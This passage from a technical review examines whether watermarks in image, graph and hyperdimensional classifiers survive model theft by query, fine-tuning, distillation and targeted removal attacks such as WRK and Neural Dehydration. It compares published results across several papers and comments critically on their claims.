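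All five methods lost some of the watermark, and none was consistently the best. On transformer networks, the most durable watermark came from a method designed to withstand small parameter changes. When the trigger was noise, the watermark success rate rose and fell during training, even at the smallest step size tested, so a thief's success could depend on when training stops. The charts show the watermark over time, not against accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy a thief would lose by removing it.

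Ngo and colleagues sometimes restored a weakened watermark by retraining the classifier on the owner's ordinary training pictures, without any triggers. In some cases the rate returned to 100%. This worked best when the triggers were photographs of house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-10 pictures, and worst when they were ordinary pictures with text added. They propose that the original's parameters had reached values that suited both the main task and the watermark, that gentle fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to those values, and that retraining on the old data can then move them back.

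An owner could use this in a dispute over a stolen file. To do the retraining, the owner would need either a judge with access to the suspect model or a hosting service that lets customers fine-tune it.

#### Fine-tuning the copy

The same remedy failed on models copied by query. Ngo and colleagues made copies using hard labels for the original's training pictures, then trained them for another 30 epochs on the same pictures with correct labels. The watermark didn't recover, and some of the higher rates fell. They think this is because the copy learned its parameters separately, so retraining doesn't bring them back to the original's.

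For an owner worried about theft by query, this small experiment is more relevant than the larger tests on originals. It tests what happens when a thief fine-tunes a copy on correct labels for the same task. Before this extra training, the ResNet-18 copies had these watermark success rates:

| Triggers | EWE | The other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 69.00% | 33.00–46.00% |
| Adversarial examples | 65.00% | 12.50–26.00% |
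| Noise | 65.50% | 0.00% |
| Added text | 8.50% | 1.50–6.50% |

The high rates for house numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because an unmarked classifier might also label many of these pictures "airplane", the assigned class. The EWE results add to the earlier disagreement about that watermark, for which Mei and colleagues found a rate of only 0.60% with hard labels. Ngo and colleagues' EWE originals were only about 82% accurate, so the originals' answers may have contained more mistakes that carried the watermark, though the triggers and training also differed.

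A thief may instead adapt the copy to a new task. Jia and colleagues stole a classifier of German traffic signs and fine-tuned the copy on a different set of signs. Training only the final layers gave 98.25% accuracy on the new signs and left the EWE watermark unaffected. Training every layer raised accuracy to 98.56%. Larger training steps weakened the watermark, but it disappeared only after the copy had lost what it learned from the original.

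The researchers had to replace the copy's output layer with one that matched the original's classes before they could check the watermark. An owner with only black-box access to the suspect model couldn't do that. If the new service can't output the class assigned to the triggers, the usual ownership test won't work, even if the network still recognises them.

### Copying the copy

A thief can query the first copy freely and train a second copy on its answers. If the first copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the original on the thief's pictures, the second copy trains on almost the same data as the first did. The second copy should therefore be much like the first, including its watermark.

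The table gives Mei and colleagues' results from copying T2S originals twice with soft labels. In each row, both thefts used the same source of query data.

| Original's dataset | Query data | First copy's accuracy | Second copy's accuracy | First copy's watermark | Second copy's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 86.87% | 86.84% | 99.87% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 87.78% | 87.99% | 100% | 100% |
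| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 65.80% | 66.56% | 97.40% | 96.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 65.44% | 65.89% | 98.52% | 100% |

Accuracy changed by less than one point in every case, and the watermark success rate never fell by more than 0.67 points. T2S trains only the original model to pass on its watermark, but the first copy evidently acquires enough of that ability to pass the watermark on again.

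Using hard labels in the second round would test the watermark more severely. The thief controls the first copy and can ignore its probabilities, even if the original model supplied probabilities too. In a single theft from the CIFAR-100 original, hard labels reduced the watermark to 68.68% and lowered accuracy by about six points compared with soft labels. Several rounds might reduce both the watermark and accuracy further.

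Copying a copy can be much more effective against DAWN. Szyller and colleagues report that a thief with unlimited natural pictures can remove the watermark by copying the stolen model again or fine-tuning it, without losing accuracy. Both attacks fail when data is limited. Pruning also removes the watermark, but it makes the copy less accurate.

The type of watermark probably explains much of the difference from T2S. All T2S triggers have the same stamped pattern, whereas copies of a model protected by DAWN memorise unrelated false labels one by one. Inside these copies, the activations for the triggers were scattered among those for ordinary pictures, with no common response.

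This may also explain why the amount of data matters so much for DAWN. Suppose a thief has sent 100,000 pictures and received 109 false answers. If the thief queries the first copy with 100,000 new pictures, the second copy is never trained on the 109 triggers, so it doesn't learn their false labels. If the thief has to reuse the old pictures, the first copy repeats the false answers it has memorised, and the second copy can learn them too.

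Szyller and colleagues argue that most thieves have limited data, and give medical imaging as an example. That is reasonable for chest scans, but a thief who copies a classifier of cars and animals can easily find new pictures. A second copying could be a serious threat to DAWN for that kind of service.

Model size may also matter. The classifiers in the DAWN experiments ranged from about 60,000 to 21 million parameters, and some of the smaller ones were worse at memorising isolated false labels. A thief could choose a small network for the second copy, though it might also learn the main task less well. The two papers used different watermarks, networks and query data, so they don't show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could settle this by copying DAWN and T2S originals twice in succession with the same networks, using new pictures for the second round in some runs and the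 old ones in others.

### Adding correct labels

A thief who knows the true classes of some query pictures can combine them with the original's answers. Suppose the thief gives the correct label a weight of $\beta$ and the original's probabilities $p_f(x)$ a weight of $1-\beta$. For each picture, the training loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities are

$$q(x)=(1-\beta)\,p_f(x)+\beta\,e_y$$

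where $e_y$ gives a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. For example, the original might wrongly give a truck a probability of 0.60 for "frog" and 0.30 for "truck". With $\beta=0.5$, the copy learns 0.30 for "frog" and 0.65 for "truck", so the mistake no longer determines its answer.

Fainter traces of the watermark also shrink. If the original gives a bus a probability of 0.004 for "willow tree", the copy now learns 0.002. Correct labels should therefore weaken a watermark that depends on such small probabilities, but may not erase it.

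This may explain the distillation result of Mei and colleagues, in which combining soft labels with correct ones cut the T2S watermark to 73.87% on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. They intended it as a test of an owner compressing a ResNet-18 into a smaller MobileNet-v2, but a thief with the same data could do the same through a service that returns soft labels. On CIFAR-100, the smaller networks had these results:

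| Watermark | Accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SSW, pre-trained | 67.40% | 56.60% |
| SSW, from scratch | 68.01% | 45.40% |
| T2S | 68.13% | 80.67% |

These averages would still be strong evidence of copying, since unmarked models matched well under 1% of the triggers on CIFAR-100. Individual copies could differ, however. On CIFAR-10, the rate for SSW trained from scratch averaged 60.00% with a standard deviation of 31.75 points, so some copies may have kept very little of the watermark.

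The researchers attribute the drop to the correct labels, but the change of architecture could explain part of it. When they earlier used soft labels to steal the original CIFAR-10 model, copies that differed only in architecture scored 99.96% and 80.53%. Training MobileNet-v2 on the original's soft labels without the correct labels would separate the two causes.

Such a thief would have done at least as well by training on the labels alone. On CIFAR-10, an unwatermarked ResNet-18 trained on the same labelled pictures was about as accurate as the network distilled from the T2S original, and on CIFAR-100 it was two percentage points more accurate. Jia and colleagues make the same point about any thief who can get a dataset labelled by another source.

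The argument is weaker for a thief with only a few thousand labelled pictures, which may be too few to train a competitive classifier from scratch but enough to correct some of the mistakes in a stolen one. Repeating the distillation with correct labels for 1%, 10% and 50% of the pictures would show whether the watermark can fall below the owner's threshold while stealing is still worthwhile.

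## Can a thief find and erase the watermark without losing accuracy?

A thief can often erase the watermark with little loss of accuracy. A few thousand labelled pictures are enough to remove most of the older CIFAR-10 watermarks from a stolen copy, and accuracy drops by about one point. Two recent watermarks have resisted removal much better, though mostly in tests run by their designers, and the tests of one leave out theft by query. Published experiments also tend to obscure a practical problem for the thief, who can't tell whether an attack has worked because only the owner has the trigger set.

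### How targeted removal works

Unlike fine-tuning and compression, targeted removal attacks start from a guess about how the watermark works inside the network. They fall into four main families.

A thief who tries to reconstruct the trigger assumes the owner used one mark and one assigned class. For each class, the thief looks for the smallest change that makes the copy put almost any picture in that class. Suppose changing 30 pixels is enough for "frog", while every other class takes 300 or more. "Frog" then probably has a planted shortcut, and the thief can train the copy to answer correctly despite the change. The reconstructed mark doesn't have to match the owner's, because networks usually respond to many similar marks.

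A thief who uses a pruning attack assumes that the watermark has its own neurons. The thief removes neurons that ordinary pictures rarely activate, or that react unusually strongly to small changes in the input.

A thief can use a forgetting attack without guessing the trigger. The thief disturbs the copy's parameters, then retrains it on labelled pictures to restore its accuracy. None of these pictures is a trigger, so the retraining restores performance on the main task but not necessarily the watermark.

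The fourth family targets the boundaries between classes. Many owners make triggers by marking ordinary pictures. A stamped truck that the copy classifies as a frog therefore lies close to a plain truck but on the other side of a boundary. WRK (watermark removal attack), which Xiao and colleagues introduced along with CFW, scrambles the copy's answers near ordinary pictures, where such triggers probably lie. It uses correctly labelled pictures to preserve the copy's answers on ordinary pictures, and a forgetting step in the last layer weakens what remains of the watermark.

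Entanglement should increase the accuracy lost by removing the watermark. The linear model of fine-tuning given earlier applies in both directions, so training the copy to give a trigger $w$ a new answer also changes its answer to an ordinary input $x$, unless $w$ and $x$ are orthogonal. The more they overlap, the more the copy loses accuracy on the main task.

Xiao and colleagues present a theorem that extends this idea to networks with several layers. Let $\varphi(x)$ list how much the network's output for $x$ changes with each parameter. They state that for a trigger $w$ and an ordinary input $x$, $|\varphi(w)\cdot\varphi(x)|$ is at least as large as their entanglement, the lowest cosine similarity between their activations in any layer. This can't be right as stated, because $|\varphi(w)\cdot\varphi(x)|$ depends on the size of the activations and cosine similarity doesn't. For example,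 in the network $\theta_2R(\theta_1x)$ with both parameters equal to 1, a trigger of 0.1 and an ordinary input of 0.2 have an entanglement of 1, but $\varphi(w)\cdot\varphi(x)=0.1\times0.2+0.1\times0.2=0.04$.

Entanglement may still make a watermark harder to remove. In the experiments, the margin-based watermark was both less entangled and easier to remove than EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend.

### The 2021 comparison

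Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2021. Only three, EWE, Frontier Stitching and DAWN, were claimed to withstand every kind of removal. The attacks altered inputs, changed the model's parameters or extracted a copy of the model. For the first two kinds, the attacker usually had the original model's file, so the extraction results are the most relevant to theft by query. An attack succeeded if it brought the watermark below the owner's threshold and lowered accuracy by no more than five points. The owner and the attacker could each choose the best of several settings.

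No watermark withstood every attack. Altering the inputs often weakened a watermark but seldom removed it. Changing the parameters removed every watermark except EWE on ImageNet. Extraction was the most effective category of attack, and the most effective single method was transfer learning, which starts the copy from a pre-trained network.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train an unmarked classifier | 1 hour | 100 hours |
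| Time for transfer learning | about 40% of that | 23 hours |
| Unlabelled pictures needed for transfer learning | about 5,000 | at least 500,000 |
| Accuracy lost to the best attack on each watermark | under 1 point | 3 points for EWE, at most 2 for the others |

At the cloud prices of the time, training the ImageNet classifier from scratch cost about $43 and transfer learning about $10. Lukas and colleagues concluded that computing costs wouldn't deter anyone. Getting the pictures was a bigger obstacle, since the thief needed ones from the same source as the original's training data. When the thief had only unrelated pictures, nearly all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the researchers couldn't produce an accurate copy.

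The researchers suggest that transfer learning works well because the copy keeps the simple visual features it learned for the earlier task, which leaves less room for a watermark that depends on such features. Two watermarks, Noise and Blackmarks (which uses adversarial examples as triggers), survived transfer learning on ImageNet, so no single attack removed every watermark. But the researchers report that combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets.

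The results for DAWN don't quite fit this account. Lukas and colleagues say that transfer learning alone removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but their results table lists DAWN as surviving it there. Elsewhere they say that only smooth retraining removed DAWN on that dataset. In this attack, the thief queries several altered versions of each picture and averages the replies. They may have counted DAWN as already removed in the other tests, because they used smooth retraining to make the copy that those tests started from.

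DAWN's designers proposed a protection against averaged replies but did not test it on real thefts. The version of DAWN that Lukas and colleagues describe includes this protection, but smooth retraining still removed the watermark on both datasets.

The comparison predates MEA-Defender, SSW, T2S and CFW, so it is now partly of historical interest. Its most useful lesson for later work is that a watermark can withstand several attacks separately and still fail when a thief combines two of them.

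### Removal from originals and from copies

Xiao and colleagues tested eight earlier removal methods and WRK on CIFAR-10 classifiers with four different watermarks. The attacker had 2,500 correctly labeled training pictures, 5% of the training set. The main results are for the original classifiers, as if the thief had obtained the model file. An appendix gives the results for copies, which a thief would make by querying the original.

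The table gives watermark success rates for five of the earlier methods. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF reconstruct the trigger, fine-pruning removes neurons, and SEAM and FST induce forgetting.

| Method | EWE, original | EWE, copy | MEA-Defender, original | MEA-Defender, copy | Blend, original | Blend, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.88% | 99.65% | 96.50% | 99.20% | 99.95% | 39.44% |
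| Neural Cleanse | nothing found | 96.67% | 47.68% | 75.54% | 2.22% | 1.49% |
| BTI-DBF | 12.65% | 10.21% | 32.24% | 20.35% | 77.96% | 3.15% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.99% | 81.67% | 89.54% | 62.10% | 89.14% | 41.53% |
| SEAM | 22.89% | 10.23% | 64.62% | 35.54% | 87.64% | 5.45% |
| FST | 23.55% | 5.31% | 6.78% | 5.20% | 57.51% | 14.15% |
| WRK | 8.75% | 5.88% | 7.64% | 4.76% | 9.80% | 2.81% |

On the original models, each of the eight earlier removal methods left at least one watermark with a success rate above 50%. WRK reduced every watermark's success rate to below 10%. EWE's success rate fell from 99.88% to 8.75%, while accuracy fell only from 91.98% to 91.44%.

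The results were different on the copies, where FST removed slightly more of EWE than WRK did, and BTI-DBF and SEAM reduced it to about 10%, below the 17.53% that Xiao and colleagues measured for unmarked models. They describe the trends on originals and copies as similar, but their claim that earlier methods fail against entangled watermarks fits the originals much better. WRK's main advantage on the copies is a smaller loss of accuracy, which was 0.64 points for the EWE copy, compared with 1.90 for FST.

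A watermark can apparently be easier to erase from the copy than from the original, even when its success rate on the copy is near 100%. This may be because the original trained on the triggers themselves, whereas the copy learned the watermark from traces in other answers. The copy may therefore be less confident in the assigned answers, which researchers could check by comparing both models' confidence before any removal.

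Pruning worked least well. One pruning method, CLP, lowered the accuracy of the EWE copy from 89.15% to 68.33%, but the copy still gave the assigned answer to 99.98% of the triggers. This fits the earlier finding that EWE's triggers share neurons with the main task.

#### Why WRK combines two methods

Tests on the originals show what each part of WRK contributes.

| Watermark | Scrambled boundaries only | FST only | Both (WRK) |
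|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 12.30% | 23.55% | 8.75% |
| MEA-Defender | 72.15% | 6.78% | 7.64% |
| Blend | 45.20% | 57.51% | 9.80% |

Scrambling the boundaries accounts for most of the removal of EWE, whose triggers carry a small added mark. It has little effect on MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine whole pictures, perhaps because these triggers lie further from any one ordinary picture. Neither part of the removal method is enough on its own against Blend, but together they remove most of the watermark. A thief who doesn't know which watermark the owner used therefore gains a lot from using both parts.

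The method also worked on the larger photographs of ImageNette, though with a greater loss of accuracy. It reduced EWE in the original model from 99.95% to 10.55% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

#### What remains can still be evidence

Xiao and colleagues say that after WRK, models with any of the four watermarks give the assigned answer to triggers less often than unmarked models do. Their figures support this for EWE and the margin-based watermark, but not for MEA-Defender or Blend. Unmarked models gave the assigned answer to 0.96% of MEA-Defender's triggers and 1.53% of Blend's, while the original watermarked models still gave it to 7.64% and 9.80% after WRK.

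With a baseline of about 1%, an owner needs only 4 matches in 100 triggers to accuse a single suspect. If the triggers are independent, the MEA-Defender original would produce at least 4 matches about 95% of the time after WRK, and the copy, which matches on 4.76% of triggers, would do so about 70% of the time. Sending more triggers would raise both chances. For Blend's copy, the owner would need 5 matches and would get them only about 15% of the time.

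This calculation assumes that unmarked models are the right comparison. WRK changes a network's answers to unusual pictures, so it might make an unmarked model match more or fewer of the triggers. The owner would need to measure the baseline again on unmarked models after applying WRK to them.

### Choosing an attack without the trigger set

The researchers could measure how much of a watermark each attack removed, as the figures above show. A thief can measure only accuracy, which is a poor guide to how much of the watermark remains.

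Xiao and colleagues ran WRK on the EWE original at nine strengths. Afterwards, the watermark success rate ranged from 0.86% to 90.99%, but accuracy ranged only from 88.19% to 91.82%. The most accurate result also had the highest watermark success rate. For MEA-Defender, the most accurate of the nine results also had the highest watermark success rate, 82.38%. A thief who chose the strength that preserved the most accuracy would have kept the watermark in both cases.

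A cautious thief would use a stronger attack than seemed necessary. For EWE, the three strongest attacks left at most 4.02% of the watermark and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 points. For MEA-Defender, they lowered accuracy by five or six points on average, with large differences between runs, and in one case still left 24.57% of the watermark. A thief without the trigger set could therefore lose several points of accuracy instead of about one.

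The thief could instead practise on their own classifier with a similar watermark, then use the strength that worked there. This would require a good guess about the owner's design. Lukas and colleagues gave their attacker a comparable advantage. In most of their tests, the attacker knew which watermark the owner had chosen, though not its settings. Their combined attack is more worrying for owners partly because it doesn't depend on that knowledge.

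The thief could also train a classifier on the labelled pictures without stealing anything. Judging by Oliynyk and colleagues' results for pre-trained networks, 2,500 pictures might give an accuracy between 82% and 89%, compared with 88.51% for the EWE copy after WRK. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently, but it suggests that stealing a classifier and removing its watermark may gain the thief only a few points of accuracy on a task like CIFAR-10, where public models work well. The gain could be much larger on a specialised task with no suitable pre-trained network.

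### When removal makes a classifier more accurate

WRK was the further training mentioned earlier that raised the margin-based original's accuracy from 73.77% to 82.50%. The gain came from restoring data augmentation and had little to do with how WRK attacks watermarks. FST and SEAM also raised the same classifier's accuracy, to 83.17% and 81.52%.

An owner who uses a watermark like this gives the attacker two reasons to remove it. Normally an attacker weighs some lost accuracy against the risk of detection, but here the same training improves the product and destroys the evidence. After WRK, the classifier gave the assigned answer to only 4% of its triggers on average. (With ten triggers, that is less than one match per test.)

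A thief who copied the model by query didn't get this improvement. WRK barely changed the accuracy of the margin-based copy, which went from 71.32% to 71.11%. The copy had learned from answers that were often wrong, and 2,500 correct labels were apparently too few to undo that. The copy also had no watermark to remove, since it matched no more triggers than an unmarked model.

Other copies became slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, WRK raised the accuracy of a copy made with ActiveThief from 85.89% to 87.26%. The model it was copied from carried CFW, which doesn't interfere with augmentation, so the correctly labelled pictures probably account for the gain.

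### How CFW withstands WRK

WRK looks for triggers that are close to ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues designed CFW with this weakness of other watermarks in mind. Its triggers are unrelated pictures gathered into a made-up class, so no boundary separates them from plain versions of the same pictures.

The table gives their results for copies of image classifiers, measured with the test that counts both the assigned label and a second one. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones.

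| Dataset | Theft | Score before WRK | Score after WRK | Unmarked models | Accuracy before WRK | Accuracy after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MExMI | 94.00% | 79.33% | 12.00% | 89.29% | 88.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 88.00% | 74.67% | 12.00% | 85.89% | 87.26% |
| CIFAR-20 | MExMI | 85.33% | 70.67% | 6.67% | 80.64% | 80.18% |
| CIFAR-20 | ActiveThief | 81.33% | 64.67% | 6.67% | 71.41% | 72.15% |
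| ImageNette | MExMI | 86.67% | 76.67% | 11.35% | 86.04% | 84.35% |
| ImageNette | ActiveThief | 83.33% | 73.33% | 11.35% | 85.32% | 84.49% |

According to the paper's summary, at least 70.15% of the watermark survives theft followed by WRK. But the CIFAR-20 copy made with ActiveThief scored only 64.67%, and no score in the results table is exactly 70.15%. The difference hardly matters to an owner, because 64.67% is still nearly ten times the rate for unmarked models.

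Counting a second label doesn't explain CFW's success either. With only the assigned label counted, CFW copies still scored 65.60% on CIFAR-10, 56.00% on CIFAR-20 and 61.33% on ImageNette after WRK. When Xiao and colleagues counted a second label for other watermarks, CIFAR-10 copies scored 22.34% for EWE, 16.49% for Blend and 15.52% for MEA-Defender.

However, the same researchers designed both the attack, WRK, and the defence, CFW. They built WRK to exploit a feature that CFW lacks, so it is unsurprising that WRK failed to remove CFW. An attack designed against CFW would be a harder test. For example, a thief who knew that the watermark depended on unrelated pictures sharing one label could train the copy to spread such pictures over many classes. CFW might withstand this too, because the thief wouldn't know which kinds of picture the owner had chosen.

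In their tests on CIFAR-10 copies, none of the earlier methods reduced CFW's score below 72.67%, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two methods that reduced it that far, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, try to reconstruct a trigger, and Xiao and colleagues argue that CFW escapes such methods because its triggers have no common pattern to reconstruct. Both lowered the score slightly more than WRK, which left it at 79.33%. They may have worked simply by retraining the copy, since adversarial training, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger, lowered the score almost as far, to 73.33%.

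Fine-pruning left a score of 96.67% but reduced the copy's accuracy to 67.33%, so the high score is less impressive than it looks, for the reason given earlier about badly damaged classifiers.

### Neural Dehydration and SEW

Neural Dehydration, a 2024 attack, is a more specialised form of trigger reconstruction. It recovers substitutes for the owner's triggers from the marked classifier itself, then uses them to make the classifier forget the assigned answers. Xiao and colleagues didn't include it among their eight earlier methods. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SEW* on ten existing watermarks and one of their own. Here too the attack and the defence share researchers, as two of the people behind SEW had also worked on Neural Dehydration.

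On the original CIFAR-10 classifiers, Neural Dehydration reduced the success rates of eight of the ten existing watermarks to 23% or less. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points. EWE's success rate dropped from 100% to 4.67%, while accuracy fell by half a point.

Such attacks work because a network that has learned one mark also responds to many similar ones, and the thief needs to find only one of these. With specificity-enhanced watermarking (SEW), the owner tries to make the original respond only to the exact mark. The owner trains it on marked pictures with the assigned label, as usual, and also on pictures with a slightly altered mark and their correct labels.

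To measure the effect, Qiu and colleagues add random noise to the triggers until the assigned class is no more probable than the next most probable class. The standard deviation of that noise is the watermark's noise tolerance, and a low value means few substitutes should work. The table compares SEW with some of the other watermarks after three reconstruction attacks. ISSBA gives every picture a different, nearly invisible mark, and exponential weighting trains the network so that the watermark depends mainly on the network's largest parameters.

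| Watermark | Noise tolerance | Neural Dehydration | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.3505 | 4.00% | 6.33% | 16.67% |
| EWE | 0.3862 | 4.67% | 20.67% | 95.33% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.1138 | 88.67% | 62.67% | 97.67% |
| Abstract images | 0.0663 | 14.67% | 76.33% | 97.00% |
| ISSBA | 0.0371 | 4.33% | 79.00% | 85.67% |
| SEW without altered marks | 0.3569 | 2.67% | 7.67% | 8.00% |
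| SEW | 0.0364 | 98.67% | 97.67% | 98.33% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for SEW. Both watermarks use the same small patch of random pixels, and training on altered marks raised the success rate after Neural Dehydration from 2.67% to 98.67%. That training lowered the original's accuracy only from 93.03% to 92.79%. Fine-tuning and pruning removed SEW only when they also ruined the classifier.

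Low noise tolerance can't be the whole explanation. ISSBA has almost the same tolerance as SEW, but Neural Dehydration reduced ISSBA to 4.33%. Exponential weighting has three times the tolerance and kept 88.67%. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a watermark also affect how well it resists removal.

They also give a striking estimate of how many substitutes SEW eliminates. The patch has 6 × 6 pixels with three colour values each, or 108 numbers, so they raise the ratio of the two tolerances to the 108th power:

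$$\left(\frac{0.0364}{0.3569}\right)^{108}\approx10^{-107}$$

This compares the volumes of two regions in 108 dimensions, where even halving the tolerance would shrink the volume by a factor of about $10^{32}$. A thief reconstructing the mark follows changes in the network's output towards one that works, rather than searching at random, so the volume is a poor measure of how hard the search is.

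A thief could try to avoid detection by adding noise to every picture the service receives, which slightly alters the owner's mark. In a test, noise that reduced SEW's success rate from 100% to 15% also reduced accuracy from 92.97% to 62.56%, which is too low for a commercial service.

These results are all for original classifiers. Qiu and colleagues consider people who download an openly published classifier and misuse it. They leave out extraction, arguing that anyone with enough data and computing power to make a copy would probably train a classifier independently. The transfer learning results of Lukas and colleagues weaken that argument, at least for CIFAR-10, where about 5,000 unlabelled pictures were enough to make a copy.

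SEW might also do badly against theft by query for the same reason it resists reconstruction. It trains the original to answer correctly whenever the mark isn't exact, so the original's answer to a picture that happens to resemble the trigger would not help the copy learn the watermark. T2S and EWE train the original to do the opposite. Stealing a SEW original with soft labels and measuring the copy's watermark success rate would show how much protection against theft by query an owner has to give up to use SEW. If the watermark survived, running Neural Dehydration on the copy would show whether it still resisted removal.

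## Do the results hold beyond image classifiers?

Ordinary watermarks disappear from copies of graph, speech and sensor classifiers much as they do from copies of image classifiers. Class-feature watermarks, which group unrelated inputs into a made-up class, survive theft about as well on text and audio as on images. But there is less evidence than for images, and few experiments test the newer watermarks on other kinds of data.

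### Graph classifiers

A graph neural network classifies the items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations, using each item's features and those of its neighbours. It can also classify whole networks, such as molecules.

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve attacks against twelve defences on ten graphs. Nine of the attacks normally query with real data, and three generate their own queries. Four of the defences are embedded watermarks. A fifth, Integrity, is a fingerprint, which records the original model's answers to chosen inputs without changing the model. The other seven are meant to make the answers less useful to a thief by adding noise, rounding the probabilities or reacting to suspicious queries.

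Stealing a graph classifier takes very few queries. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the better attacks produced copies with at most a few hundred queries. These copies were about 80% accurate, as good as the original at 79.4%. With proportionally similar query budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs.

A thief without a real graph also did surprisingly well. Averaged over seven graphs and all budgets, the best attack with synthetic queries reached almost 90% fidelity, whereas DFME needed 20 million queries to copy an image classifier. I would treat this result with some caution, because one of the three synthetic attacks scored 16.5 points higher on Cora than the closest result its inventors published.

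Zhao and colleagues conclude that classifiers are harder to copy on graphs whose links usually join items of different classes, but the evidence is mixed. Copies reached only 77% fidelity on RomanEmpire, a graph of this kind, but at least 93% on AmazonRatings, where just over half of the links also join different classes. The best copies reached 75 to 82% on a large citation network whose links mostly join papers of the same class. The number of classes may explain part of this variation, since RomanEmpire has 18 and the citation network has 40, compared with five for AmazonRatings. It can't explain all of it, because copies of a 15-class original reached about 99%.

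Most of the seven defences that alter the model's answers did little to hinder theft. Two were more effective, but they often made the original model less accurate for honest customers. On the citation network Cora, both roughly halved its accuracy. One of them, PRADA, did much better on CiteSeer, another citation network. It reduced the fidelity of the simplest attack to 33.5%, compared with about 91% under milder defences, and left the original 69.3% accurate.

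#### Watermarks that stay behind

In the joint test, Zhao and colleagues ran every attack against every protected original and then checked the copies for the watermark. The table gives their results for Computers, a graph of products in ten classes. Fidelity is the median over the twelve attacks.

| Watermark | Fidelity | Original's watermark success rate | Copies' watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
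| BackdoorWM | 71.1% | 100% | 59.2% |
| RandomWM | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7% |
| SurviveWM | 74.6% | 100% | 10.0% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3% | 100% | 0.0% |

The two watermarks with the highest fidelity kept little or none of their signal, so agreement on ordinary inputs predicts whether a watermark survives as poorly here as it does for images.

SurviveWM's 10.0% is what random guessing would give with ten classes. On Cora, where guessing among seven classes would give 14.3%, its copies scored between 13.6% and 15.0% under eleven of the twelve attacks. The watermark probably didn't survive in these copies, but the paper that introduced SurviveWM reported that it outlasts extraction. That paper classified whole graphs and scored each run as a pass or a fail, so the figures aren't directly comparable. However, Zhao and colleagues also tried SurviveWM in its original setting and again found that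 copies lost evidence of the watermark.

The watermark may sometimes have been weak even in the original models. In a separate test of the originals, SurviveWM's median success rate over seven graphs was 21.76%. Zhao and colleagues also used the same setting for each watermark on all graphs, so an owner who tuned the watermark to a particular graph might do better.

BackdoorWM's 59.2% on Computers may mean that about six copies in ten kept the whole watermark and the rest lost it, rather than that a typical copy kept about 60% of it. The copies on Cora split this way, because the reported averages and standard deviations are possible only if every copy gave the assigned answer either to all of the triggers or to none. For example, an average of 33.3% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points requires two copies at 0% and one at 100%.

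The triggers would then provide no more evidence than a single trigger. The results for Computers and Cora don't include rates for unmarked models, so they don't show how often such a model would give all of the assigned answers.

BackdoorWM's survival also depended on the queries. On Cora, it averaged 67% under the three attacks that generate their own queries and 22% under the other nine. DFME had a similar effect on an ordinary image watermark, though each average here comes from few copies. More queries or more detailed answers didn't reliably help the owner. On RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM scored between 0% and 5.9% in nine combinations of query budget and answer type.

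The fingerprint was not clearly better. On Computers, copies agreed with 48.0% of the fingerprint's recorded answers, and their median fidelity on ordinary inputs was 49.1%. On Photo, another product graph, agreement was 51.0% and median fidelity was 75.7%. An owner would need to know how often independent models give the recorded answers before using either result as evidence.

### Hyperdimensional classifiers

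A hyperdimensional classifier uses a fixed rule to turn each input into a very long vector (10,000 numbers here). It stores one vector of the same length, called a prototype, for each class, and predicts the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the input's vector. Training changes only the prototypes, so these classifiers need little enough computation for small devices.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* tested three versions of these classifiers, along with ordinary neural networks. The simplest version adds up the vectors of each class's training examples to form a prototype. The other two, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, adjust the prototypes only after a mistake, moving the correct class's prototype towards the input and the wrongly predicted class's prototype away from it.

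The owner used 50 triggers with random labels. They were geometric patterns for the two image datasets, and random numbers for spoken letters and for readings from a phone's motion sensors. The thief queried each original model with a fifth of the official training data, which the owner hadn't used, and received only hard labels. The last column gives the number of matches an owner would need to claim theft with a 1% risk of a false accusation.

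| Data | Model | Fidelity | Stealing loss | Copy's matches out of 50 | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary network | 98.51% | 0.89 points | 5.0 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits | AdaptHD | 93.76% | 2.07 points | 4.0 | 11 |
| Clothing pictures | Ordinary network | 91.59% | 3.51 points | 5.3 | 11 |
| Clothing pictures | AdaptHD | 88.32% | 3.12 points | 4.0 | 11 |
| Spoken letters | Ordinary network | 93.46% | 2.65 points | 3.0 | 7 |
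| Spoken letters | AdaptHD | 88.82% | 6.01 points | 3.7 | 7 |
| Motion sensors | Ordinary network | 90.82% | 4.68 points | 7.7 | 16 |
| Motion sensors | AdaptHD | 92.67% | 3.65 points | 7.7 | 16 |

The originals in the table averaged at least 47.7 matches, but every copy of them failed the test in all three runs, as did the copies of the other two versions. Across all the models, fidelity ranged from 85.10% to 98.51%, and no copy lost more than 6.82 points of accuracy on average.

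The results for the simplest version are weaker evidence about theft, because its original models barely learned the watermark. When the repeated triggers made up 1% of the training data, these models scored near chance. For clothing pictures, the watermark still failed the stricter test (0.1% risk) when the triggers made up 50%.

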